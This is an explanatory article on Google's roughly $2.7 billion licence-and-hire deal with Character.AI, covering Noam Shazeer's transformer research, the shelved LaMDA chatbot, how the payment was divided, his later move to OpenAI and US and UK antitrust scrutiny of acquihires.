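# Google's $2.7 billion Character.AI deal, Noam Shazeer's return and his departure for OpenAI

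## Who is Noam Shazeer, and why did he leave Google in 2021?

Noam Shazeer is an American software engineer and one of the eight inventors of the transformer, the neural-network design used in today's chatbots. He left Google in 2021, after the company declined to release a chatbot he had worked on with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas. The two founded Character.AI, a startup whose users talk to artificial characters. In August 2024 both men returned to Google as part of a licensing deal, and Shazeer became a technical co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) put the deal at $2.7 billion. On 17 June 2026, about 22 months after his return, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI, which he called "a difficult decision" in a post that Calcalist reproduced. Character Technologies, the legal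 entity that runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

Google's 2024 transaction with Character.AI was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. Such deals are also called "reverse acquihires" or "hackquisitions". In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer acquires the whole company, mainly to obtain its staff. On the day of the announcement, *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* (Goldman, 2024) called hiring a startup's founders and some of its staff the "new blueprint" for big technology companies. Microsoft also made such a deal with Inflection in 2024, and Amazon made two, with Adept and Covariant, according to *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024).

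### The research behind his reputation

Shazeer won a gold medal with a perfect score at the 1994 International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics and computer science at Duke University and joined Google in 2000 as one of its early employees. One of his first achievements there was a better spelling corrector for the search engine. He is known in AI largely for work he published between 2017 and 2019, much of it about making language models perform better with the same amount of computing.

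A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Until 2017 the leading models were recurrent, which means that they processed a text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once cannot work on a whole sentence together. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and relied on a mechanism called attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights:

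Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The calculation for one position doesn't depend on the result for an earlier one, so training can cover all positions at once. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. A transformer runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel (eight in the original model), and each can pick up a different kind of relation between words. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The score was more than two points above the best earlier systems.

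The eight authors claimed equal credit and listed themselves in random order, but a footnote describes what each contributed. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working models. Shazeer proposed much of the mechanism that made the idea work, including the scaled formula above, the multiple heads and a way of marking word order. Garfinkle (2024) reports in *Character.AI’s Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI* that other papers had cited the work more than 125,000 times by August 2024, although Shazeer told her that hardly anyone had reacted when it came out.

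Five months before the transformer paper, Shazeer was the lead author of a paper on another way to limit the computation large models need. An ordinary network uses all its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process every input, so a bigger model needs more computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) weakened the link between size and computation with a mixture-of-experts layer. The layer contains up to thousands of small networks, called "experts", and a gating network that scores them for each input. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the input, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

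Their largest low-computation model had 4,096 experts and used four at a time. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 24% lower than that of ordinary models using the same amount of computation. After ten passes through the training text, it reached a perplexity of 34.1, against 34.7 for the best published system, with 6% of the computation. The older system did better than both results after a hundred passes, and only a mixture-of-experts model that used more computation beat it. The gating network tends to choose the same few experts, which then improve faster and are chosen even more often, so the team added a penalty for uneven use. The method saves computation but not memory, since the idle experts still have to be stored.

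In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), a paper he wrote alone, Shazeer proposed a way for trained transformers to generate text faster. A transformer writes one token at a time, and at each step the chip has to fetch the keys and values of all the earlier tokens from memory, separately for every head. This can take far longer than the arithmetic. His method, multi-query attention, keeps a separate query for each head but lets all the heads share one set of keys and values. With eight heads, this cuts the stored data to an eighth. In his translation test, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the BLEU score on the development data slipped from 26.7 to 26.5. Training time hardly changed. Faster decoding matters to a chatbot company because it has to generate text for every reply. *GQA* (2023), by other researchers, later generalised the method.

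### The chatbot Google would not release

De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer who worked on YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. The fullest account of what followed is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that relies heavily on unnamed people familiar with the events. The chatbot was first called Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) described it as a network of 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. They asked human judges whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation, because a bot that always answers "I don't know" makes sense but contributes nothing. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, people 86%, and the best other chatbot 56%.

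Shazeer did not co-write that paper, which has eleven authors. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Google's public announcement of Meena, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) only thanked him for his help. Shazeer gave a similar account to Sarah Wang, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023). He said that De Freitas had built the system as a "20% project", under Google's custom of letting employees spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas, and then "called me in". After Shazeer joined, the team gave the model far more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Reports differ on who was in charge. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* credits De Freitas with leading both Meena and LaMDA, whereas MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing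 Deal* describes Shazeer as the head of the LaMDA team.

In the January 2020 announcement, Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google would not offer a public demonstration for the time being because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. The team wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its GPT-2 model. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, told the Journal that Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google also had to protect its search advertising business, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Current and former employees said that executives feared for the company's reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler.

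Google's own measurements suggest that the safety argument was more than a pretext. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google trained it on 1,024 of its specialised chips for nearly 58 days. Making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for safety and factual accuracy. Further training on examples labelled by people improved both, but the model still fell short of human performance. In an educational test in which LaMDA played Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained facts that could not be traced to a known source. De Freitas and Shazeer had already left Google when the paper came out in January 2022. According to a footnote, they did their part while working there.

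Before that they had tried several ways around the refusal. According to Fox Business, they asked Google to give outside researchers access, then looked for ways to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane, but the public still could not use it. When the pair prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November.

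Two years later, Shazeer said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He told Wang that scale was another motive. Better designs would improve language models, he said, but the biggest gain would come from spending a billion dollars or more on one instead of a million, and nobody would spend that without first seeing a hugely valuable application. In his view, releasing a product was the way to fund the research. He was speaking to one of his investors, who had good reason to welcome a story about a slow incumbent, but the Journal's sources in and around Google describe the same dispute. Pay does not come up in either account. Google asked the two researchers to stay and continue their project, but they wanted to release it to the public.

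It is harder to say whether Google was wrong to wait. It seems to have missed a chance, since in February 2023, under pressure from the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, it announced its own chatbot, Bard, using technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. But releasing a chatbot was also risky. That same month, Microsoft had to restrict its new Bing chatbot after users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers.

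### Character.AI up to mid-2024

Character.AI opened a test version to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. Users could write a short description of a character, give it a greeting and publish it for others to talk to. The characters included Socrates, Napoleon, cartoon heroes and stock figures such as a psychologist. Shazeer had chosen entertainment partly because it let the company move quickly. He told Wang that a chatbot acting as a doctor must not give false information, but that for an artificial friend, making things up is "a feature". He wanted to push the technology ahead at once, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems", which was nearly the opposite of Google's policy when he left.

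By September 2023, users had sent more than 20 billion messages on Character.AI. Wang, an investor, said its millions of daily users spent an average of two hours a day on it, a figure Shazeer did not dispute. Capital Brief put its audience in October 2024 at 20 million people a month, most of them aged 13 to 25.

Character.AI had raised $43 million at the start, and in March 2023 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with Andreessen Horowitz among its backers. The company had no revenue at that point, as NBC Chicago noted, and was only considering a subscription. It introduced one in May 2023, at $9.99 a month.

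Most of Character.AI's expense came from its decision to train its own models. Shazeer called it a "full stack" company, meaning it built everything from the underlying model to the app, and he liked being able to change any layer to suit the others. He said the computing to train the model in use in 2023 had cost about $2 million, and that training it again would cost perhaps $500,000. $150 million would pay for 75 training runs at $2 million each, but that excludes salaries and the cost of answering millions of people for hours a day. The company also wanted a much smarter model than that one, and it was competing with companies that had far more to spend, such as OpenAI, which raised $6.6 billion in a single round in October 2024.

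That same month Dominic Perella, who had taken over as interim chief executive, said that competing had become "insanely expensive" and that even a very large startup budget could hardly pay for the most advanced models. He was defending a retreat that had already begun, so his explanation calls for some caution. The company's August statement, which Willison quoted, put more emphasis on the growing number of ready-made models and the advantage it saw in using them alongside its own. Either way, Shazeer's 2021 plan had worked only in part. He had found an application that people used for hours, but it had not brought in as much money as he thought the research needed, and Google could provide that money.

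By the summer of 2024 Character.AI had roughly 130 employees, and reporters were linking it with possible buyers. One report named xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though Musk denied any interest. On the morning of 2 August, Garfinkle published an interview from a few weeks earlier in which Shazeer said of the applications coming in 2025 and 2026, "We'll do our best to be on top of them." Later that day the companies announced that he was returning to Google.

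## What did Google pay for in August 2024, and who received the money?

Google paid Character.AI a licence fee of about $2.7 billion, according to the most widely used estimate. Character.AI seems to have passed most of it on to its shareholders, and Shazeer probably received more than anyone else. In return, Google got the right to use Character.AI's existing models and hired its two founders and about 30 of their researchers. The companies did not disclose the price when they announced the deal, so the figures come mostly from reporters' unnamed sources and from what Character.AI's leaders told their staff that day.

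### The terms

Character.AI announced the deal in a blog post on 2 August. The licence was non-exclusive, so the company could keep using its technology and license it to others. It covered the startup's "current" large language models, according to *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*, a Reuters report in ThePrint. Under that wording, Google had no right to models Character.AI might build later. The startup kept the app and its users.

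Character.AI was about to rely less on the models it had just licensed to Google. On the day of the announcement, its leaders told staff that its products would switch to open-source models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, according to a report by The Information excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. The public announcement, quoted by Tech Monitor, was less definite and kept the company's own models as an option.

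Shazeer and De Freitas joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Google's statement mentioned only "a small number of his colleagues" besides Shazeer, according to The Express Tribune's *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024). Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) reported that more than two dozen researchers moved and around 100 employees did not. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* put the group at 30, out of roughly 130 employees. Alex Heath of The Verge, in a column reposted as techyes' *Google takes another startup out of the AI race*, wrote that about 30 people were moving and roughly 140 were staying. By the last two counts, Google took between 18% and 23% of the staff. Heath described the group as the founders' research team, so Character.AI lost far more of its ability to build models than the percentage suggests.

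Perella, the new interim chief executive, had been the company's general counsel and before that a longtime executive at Snap. A source told Axios that Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz would remain on the board through the transition. The deal seems to have come together quickly, since Shazeer and his team had been interviewing candidates for chief operating officer and chief product officer as recently as the week before, according to Heath. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told staff in a memo that there would be "more details to come" on how the newcomers would fit in.

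### The price

Published reports give figures of $2 billion, $2.5 billion and $2.7 billion, but the $2.5 billion is a valuation of the company, not a payment. Character.AI's leaders told staff that investors would get about $88 a share, which they said was about 2.5 times the price in the March 2023 funding round. That round had valued the company at $1 billion, so the new price implies a valuation of about $2.5 billion, an old price of about $35 a share and roughly 28 million shares. Bloomberg reported the valuation in August 2024, and Fortune (2025) repeated it. Shareholders would have received $2.5 billion only if the deal paid the full price for every share and option.

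The other two figures come from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources for both. Within days of the announcement, it reported a licence fee of $2 billion, meant "to help buy out early investors", according to a summary by the news site OODA Loop. In September, the Journal's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* (Kruppa and Thomas, 2024) reported a higher figure. Google "wrote Character a check for around $2.7 billion", it said, as quoted in a Slashdot post of the same title, citing "people with knowledge of the deal".

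It is unclear what accounts for the extra $700 million. The August figure may have been an early estimate, or it may have left out money meant for staff or for the company itself. The other reported terms fit the later figure better. At $88 each, 28 million shares would cost about $2.5 billion, more than a $2 billion fee could cover. A $2.7 billion fee would leave about $200 million for Character.AI, which said the deal would bring it more funding. This is only a rough check, because an option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so paying one off costs less than $88, and some of the staff's options might never have led to a payment.

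Most later reports use $2.7 billion. Examples are The Information's *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau), published a year after the deal, and Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*, whose headline gives the sum in Australian dollars. These reports add little support for the figure, because they may all rely on the Journal. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* still gave the sum only as "more than $2 billion".

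### How the money was divided

Heath wrote that no shares were "technically changing hands", but also that Google was paying investors for the value of their equity. The Journal's August report suggests how both could be true. Google paid the fee to Character.AI, and the fee helped pay off the shareholders, so Google did not have to become an owner. The companies had considered an outright acquisition but concluded that regulators were unlikely to approve it.

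The table is a rough estimate of how the $2.7 billion was divided. It assumes that all shares and options together brought in the full $2.5 billion and that Shazeer owned 30–40% of the company, as reported.

| Recipient | Estimated amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | $750 million to $1 billion | 30–40% of $2.5 billion |
| Investors in the March 2023 round | about $375 million | $150 million × 2.5 |
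| De Freitas, earlier investors and staff | about $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion | the rest of the $2.5 billion |
| Character.AI | about $200 million | $2.7 billion minus $2.5 billion |

Outlook Business' *Noam Shazeer leaves Google to join OpenAI* gives the same range for Shazeer and notes that no official figure is public. His 30–40% applies to the value of the shares, not the licence fee, so taking that percentage of $2.7 billion would overstate his part. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* relates that one of the Journal's sources said he had made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake, an unusually large sum for a founder who had neither sold his company nor listed it on a stock exchange. That fits all but the top of the range. On these estimates, between 28% and 37% of Google's money went to Shazeer, and most of the rest went to people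 Google was not hiring or to the handful of colleagues who came with him.

The investors in the 2023 round gained 150% in about 17 months. Those who put in the first $43 million probably did better still, since early investors usually pay less per share. According to Axios, none of the investors moved their stake into the new arrangement. One investor was the venture firm Homebrew, whose partners had known Shazeer in their early years at Google. Its *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024) thanked Shazeer and his team and noted that the partners still owned Google shares, so they were on both sides of the transaction. An investor would be unlikely to complain in a public note of congratulation, but the return was good by any ordinary measure.

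It was also less than the investors had once hoped for. A year earlier the company had discussed raising money at a valuation of $5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns* (2024). A share would have been worth about $176 at that valuation, twice what Google's money brought. But the company never raised that round, and Heath reported that talks about a very large one had been stalling for months. Investors in Adept, whose founders and staff went to Amazon in June 2024, fared worse. Amazon's fee of about $330 million and the startup's remaining cash were enough to pay them back, according to the Journal, but the company had been worth $1 billion a year earlier.

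Character.AI's employees received cash for the shares they had already earned, at the same valuation as the investors. Siegler (2024), in *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same*, quotes The Information's account of what the leaders told staff about unvested options, which employees still had to earn by staying. These would continue to vest at $88 a share until the end of July 2026, and a fund of licence money would pay for them. Options would continue to vest after that date, but the fund would no longer guarantee a payout.

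Suppose an employee had 10,000 options vesting evenly over four years and was halfway through when the deal was announced. The 5,000 vested options would bring $440,000, less the cost of exercising them, and the other 5,000 would bring the same amount by the summer of 2026. A colleague who had just joined on the same terms would get nothing immediately and $440,000 over the next two years. That colleague's other 5,000 options would vest after the guarantee ended, and their value would depend on how Character.AI was doing by then. The scheme therefore gave people a strong reason to stay for two years and a much weaker one to stay longer. Axios wrote that the new leadership had to persuade the rank and file to remain "after others already got rich". That was true of the founders, but the employees who remained were also due money.

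The researchers who moved to Google presumably got the same price for their vested shares, since Heath did not distinguish between employees who left and those who stayed. It is less clear what happened to their unvested options. People who change employers ordinarily lose these, and the new employer often compensates them with its own shares, but it is not public whether Google did so.

Character.AI kept whatever was left, but did not say how much that was. Quartz quoted a statement that Shazeer made through a Google spokesperson on the day he left, in which he said he was confident that the licence money and the remaining team "positions Character.AI for continued success in the future". If the company did keep about $200 million, it had slightly more than the $193 million it had raised from investors since its founding, and it no longer had to pay for training large models from scratch.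 Axios thought it might still look for new investors, though for smaller sums than before. But it had lost its founders and much of its research staff, and everyone Heath had talked to agreed that it probably would not last long.

### Was the money for Shazeer or for the licence?

Officially, Google paid for the technology. Kruppa and Thomas describe Shazeer's return to Google as an added condition of the licence, and people within the company widely saw it as the main reason for the payment. Shibu (2024), in *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, also separates the official reason from the unofficial one. In Quartz's slightly broader summary of the same report, Google insiders said that the reunion with Shazeer and his senior colleagues was the biggest factor in the price.

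All this is the Journal's account of opinion inside Google, and the many articles about a $2.7 billion rehiring mostly summarise it. The employees who held that opinion may not have been the people who approved the payment. The terms of the deal are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

Google paid far more than Character.AI's models had cost to develop. Its $2.7 billion fee was 1,350 times the $2 million that Shazeer had given as the computing cost of the company's 2023 model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $2 million left out salaries, data and failed experiments, and Character.AI had kept developing its models since then. But the startup had raised only $193 million in total, and that had covered the app and serving millions of users as well as research. Google, which already had Gemini, paid 14 times that amount for a non-exclusive right to part of what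 the startup had built.

The fee matches the value of the company's shares, plus some money to keep the company going. That is roughly what a buyer would have to offer if it wanted the founders and needed the other shareholders to agree. If Google had only offered Shazeer a job, his investors would have held shares in a startup without its chief executive, and he would have had to give up a stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The licence let Google pay everyone at once. This is an inference from the numbers, but it explains why a licence to existing software was priced by the share.

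Google also paid far more per person than Microsoft had in its deal with Inflection a few months earlier. Microsoft paid around $650 million and hired most of Inflection's 70 staff, so it paid at least $9 million for each. Google's $2.7 billion, divided among the two founders and 30 researchers, comes to about $84 million each. These averages don't measure what any one researcher was worth, and Character.AI's popular product pushed up the value of its shares, though Google did not get that product.

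Some observers doubted from the start that the licence mattered. Google had not said what it would use the models for, and Heath guessed "nothing". Siegler expected the big companies to make some "bare-minimum" use of what they had licensed, and asked whether anyone could establish a fair market price for it. After the bankruptcy filing, Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, called the rights "effectively worthless", though this later judgement doesn't show what Google expected in 2024. Even if Google never ran the models, the licence may have been valuable, mainly because of the hires. It would have let the researchers keep using methods they had developed at Character.AI without a dispute over who owned them.

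Google had some reason to pay more than Shazeer's work alone might justify, because others were interested. Heath reported that Character.AI had held informal talks with possible acquirers, including Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. If Shazeer had joined a rival, Google would have gone without his work and a competitor would have gained it. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was key to bringing him back, as a vice president. Brin had said at a conference that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications, the same complaint that led Shazeer to leave in 2021.

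Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, questioned the price. He told the Journal that Shazeer was "clearly a great person in that space" but asked whether he was "20 times as good as other people", Futurism reported. The question is fair, but the fee was not just the price of one engineer. Most of the money bought out other people's shares, and about 30 other researchers came with Shazeer. It is still fair to say that Google spent the $2.7 billion to rehire him, since there would probably have been no deal of this size without him.

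### Did any of his money depend on staying?

No vesting terms for Shazeer appear to be public, nor do any clawback terms requiring him to return money if he left early. The two-year arrangement that The Information described covered Character.AI employees' options, and nothing in it indicates that it also applied to a founder who had moved to Google. According to Kruppa and Thomas, his return was a condition of the licence, but that only means he had to start work at Google, not that he had to stay for any particular period.

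The buyout may have given Shazeer very little reason to stay at Google. The Journal's source said that his hundreds of millions came from his stake in Character.AI, and a founder can normally keep the money for shares he fully owns, whatever he does next. Part of the stake may still have been unvested, because venture investors often require founders to earn their shares over four years. If Shazeer had such a schedule, starting when the company was incorporated in November 2021, he would have earned about 69% of his shares by the time of the deal. If Google had kept the schedule in place, he would have earned the rest by November 2025, seven months before he announced his move to OpenAI.

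Shazeer announced his departure about six weeks before the staff's guaranteed payouts were due to end. If he was under a similar two-year term, he had served nearly all of it and may have lost little money by leaving. But this is speculation, and the timing may be a coincidence. Google could also have given him an incentive to stay in his new job, such as shares that vested over several years or a signing payment he would have to return if he left. His contract as a vice president is not public, so it is impossible to say how much he gave up by leaving or whether OpenAI made up for it.

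## Why was the deal a licence with hires and not a takeover?

The most likely reason is that Google and Character.AI did not expect regulators to allow a takeover. A purchase would have required them to notify the US competition authorities and wait for a review, which a non-exclusive licence and job offers ordinarily do not. The deal's structure was probably lawful under the filing rules as officials had long interpreted them, but the deal could still have harmed competition.

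There is little direct evidence about motive. The Journal's report, as summarised by OODA Loop, cited only one unnamed person for the claim that the companies had ruled out an outright acquisition. The claim is plausible because the US government was suing Google over its dominance in search and advertising technology. Courts later ruled against Google in both cases. Three days after the deal, Siegler argued that in a "normal" regulatory environment Google would have bought Character.AI, just as Microsoft would have bought Inflection and Amazon would have bought Adept.

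The form also has advantages unrelated to regulators. It lets a buyer leave behind a startup's liabilities and the parts of the business it does not want, as a panellist pointed out in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. Microsoft told the British authorities that it had no use for Inflection's chatbot, users or brand because it had its own assistant, Copilot. Google may not have wanted Character.AI's app either, given its earlier caution over LaMDA.

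### What companies have to report

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 applies when a company acquires voting shares, assets or a stake in an unincorporated business such as a partnership. If the deal is large enough, both sides must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before closing. The wait is 30 days for most deals, according to Dorsey's *HSR Update* (2026). During that time, the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, and they can go to court to block the deal.

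The size limits rise with the economy, and BCLP's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Act Thresholds and Filing Fee Schedule* (2026) gives the current ones. Unless an exemption applies, a deal worth more than $133.9 million needs a filing if the companies are big enough, and one worth more than $535.5 million needs a filing whatever their size. Google's fee was about five times the higher figure, so the deal avoided notification because of what Google acquired.

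Google took no shares in Character.AI, only a licence and staff. FTC officials treat an exclusive licence as the transfer of an asset, even if it covers only a few products for a limited time. But they consider a licence exclusive only if it bars even the technology's owner from using it. An informal FTC opinion (2005) dealt with a licence that stopped the owner from licensing the technology to anyone else. The owner had no plans to use the technology, but the official considered the licence non-exclusive because the owner was still allowed to. Another FTC opinion (2009) reached the same result for a drug licence that the parties had called exclusive. Character.AI could still use and license its models, so Google's licence was clearly non-exclusive under this test.

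Hiring people does not count as acquiring an asset either. An FTC opinion from 2002 covered a very similar arrangement, in which a professional services firm was hiring partners from a competitor, paying the competitor to waive their non-compete agreements and taking non-exclusive licences to its software. The waiver payments might exceed $50 million, then the filing threshold, but an official agreed that they bought no asset and that the firms did not have to file. Microsoft's deal with Inflection had the same elements, including $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Such opinions don't bind the commission, but companies have relied on them for decades.

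### The rule against avoidance

Rule 801.90 could still have applied to the deal. Under it, the agencies disregard any arrangement made "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reviews the few cases brought under the rule.

The clearest example is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business in 2016. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review. So it put the voting shares in a specially created company and, for $6.1 billion, sold Canon a single non-voting share and options to acquire the business. Canon exercised the options nine months later, after filing for and receiving clearance. The US agencies argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because it bore all the risk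 of gain or loss. The two companies settled for $2.5 million each.

FTC staff later proposed asking whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing. If the Journal's unnamed source is right that Google and Character.AI dropped a takeover because they expected regulators to stop it, avoiding review was the benefit they wanted.

HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies on mergers, considers the test too simple. For instance, companies may deliberately price a purchase just below the threshold without breaking any rule, because they really have bought less. In the cases the firm describes, the agencies accused buyers of using agents, partnerships or options to take shares they should have reported first. Google took no shares and is not known to have taken any later step that would have given it the company. The firm allows for an exception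 when a startup grants a non-exclusive licence and then dissolves, which makes the licence exclusive in practice, but Character.AI stayed in business for more than two years before it filed for bankruptcy. A case under Rule 801.90 therefore looks weak, and the fine in the Canon case suggests that even a successful one might have cost Google little.

### What the US authorities have done

A deal that needs no merger filing can still break competition law, and the agencies can investigate it and challenge it in court after it closes. Bloomberg's *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported in May 2025 that Justice Department officials had told Google they were investigating whether it had structured the agreement to avoid a merger review. The civil inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. A Google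 spokesperson said the company had "no ownership stake" in Character.AI, which remained separate.

No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public, and it is unclear whether it is still open. The agencies had not brought an enforcement action against any deal of this type by late May 2026, according to a technology trade group's submission, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026). Gail Slater, the head of the department's antitrust division, announced her departure in February 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, called acquihires a "red flag" in March.

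Google made a similar deal despite the inquiry. In July 2025, less than two months after Bloomberg's report, it hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf and took a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. A victory for the department would have achieved little anyway, because a court could perhaps cancel the licence but could hardly order researchers back to their old employer.

The FTC has said more than the Justice Department, mostly about licence-and-hire deals in general. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review. He ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said guidance might follow, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried that big companies might hire talented people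 mainly to keep them from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

In March the FTC and the Justice Department went further and asked whether they should change their rules to cover acquihires and certain non-exclusive licences. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) described an increase in unreported deals that in practice removed a competitor. Some combined licences with hiring and left the startup "intact but not competitively viable". Changing the rules would matter more than the separate dispute over the filing form, whose expanded version a federal court struck down in February 2026, because a longer form doesn't affect companies that don't have to file.

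MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, published an interview with Ferguson on 18 June, the day after Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI. Ferguson said that the FTC had become better at finding such deals before they closed and was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. Billion-dollar acquihires made him "a little nervous", but he thought competition among language models was so intense that a buyer was more likely to want a startup's technology than to want the startup gone. He told companies "You don't need to do this anymore" and advised them to file in the ordinary way.

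### The British approach

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found a way to review such deals under its existing law. Its decision on Microsoft and Inflection, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), came a month after Google's deal with Character.AI. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not considered this kind of hiring in practice before.

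British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, not a legal entity. A buyer that acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment or individual employees, has not acquired an enterprise. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, and whether Inflection's work had in effect continued at Microsoft.

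Microsoft argued that its deal with Inflection was not a merger. It said that Inflection's employees had each chosen to resign and accept an offer, and that the deal did not depend on how many did so. It also said that the licence only protected those employees from lawsuits over using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned its products and could decide what to do with them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disagreed. It regarded the team as the core of the business because AI models soon become obsolete without the people who develop them. Microsoft had hired almost all of that team, along with its shared know-how, and the CMA considered this enough to treat the deal as a merger even without the licence.

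The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal, concluding that losing Inflection as a competitor would make no substantial difference. Inflection's chatbot had a very small share of British visits and had struggled to keep its users, and rivals could easily copy its features.

This reasoning only partly fits Character.AI. Google hired only about a fifth of its staff, but they included the founders and much of the research team, so a regulator could argue that Google had taken over the part of the business that developed models. The CMA's method also includes a market-share test. Microsoft met that test when the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, but counting ChatGPT would not have helped a case against Google. WilmerHale reports that the European Commission was also encouraging member states to refer acquihires to it when the deals were too small for its own thresholds.

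### Evasion, or a lawful way to hire?

Critics say that these deals have the same effect as a takeover but avoid merger review. A startup may keep its name, its technology and the right to license it, but these are worth much less without the people who would have improved the technology. The US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made this argument in March 2026 about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from its smaller rival Groq and hired its leaders. The argument applies well to Character.AI, which could offer its models to Google's competitors but was itself about to switch to open-source models.

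Meador's phrase "buy and kill" describes the case less well. Google may have been glad to keep Shazeer away from other interested companies, but it put him to work on Gemini.

The trade group CCIA defends structuring deals as a licence with hires. It argues that the act covers shares and assets, and that a person's labour is neither, so the FTC may have no power to demand filings for hiring. It also argues that combining a licence that needs no filing with hires that need none does not create an acquisition. In its view, such deals make companies compete for skilled people and give a struggling startup a "soft landing" when it can't afford to go on alone. CCIA adds that two broad FTC studies found no systemic harm. The studies are weak support, because one covered acquisitions from 2010 to 2019, before the current AI deals, and the other mainly concerned partnerships between cloud companies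 and AI developers.

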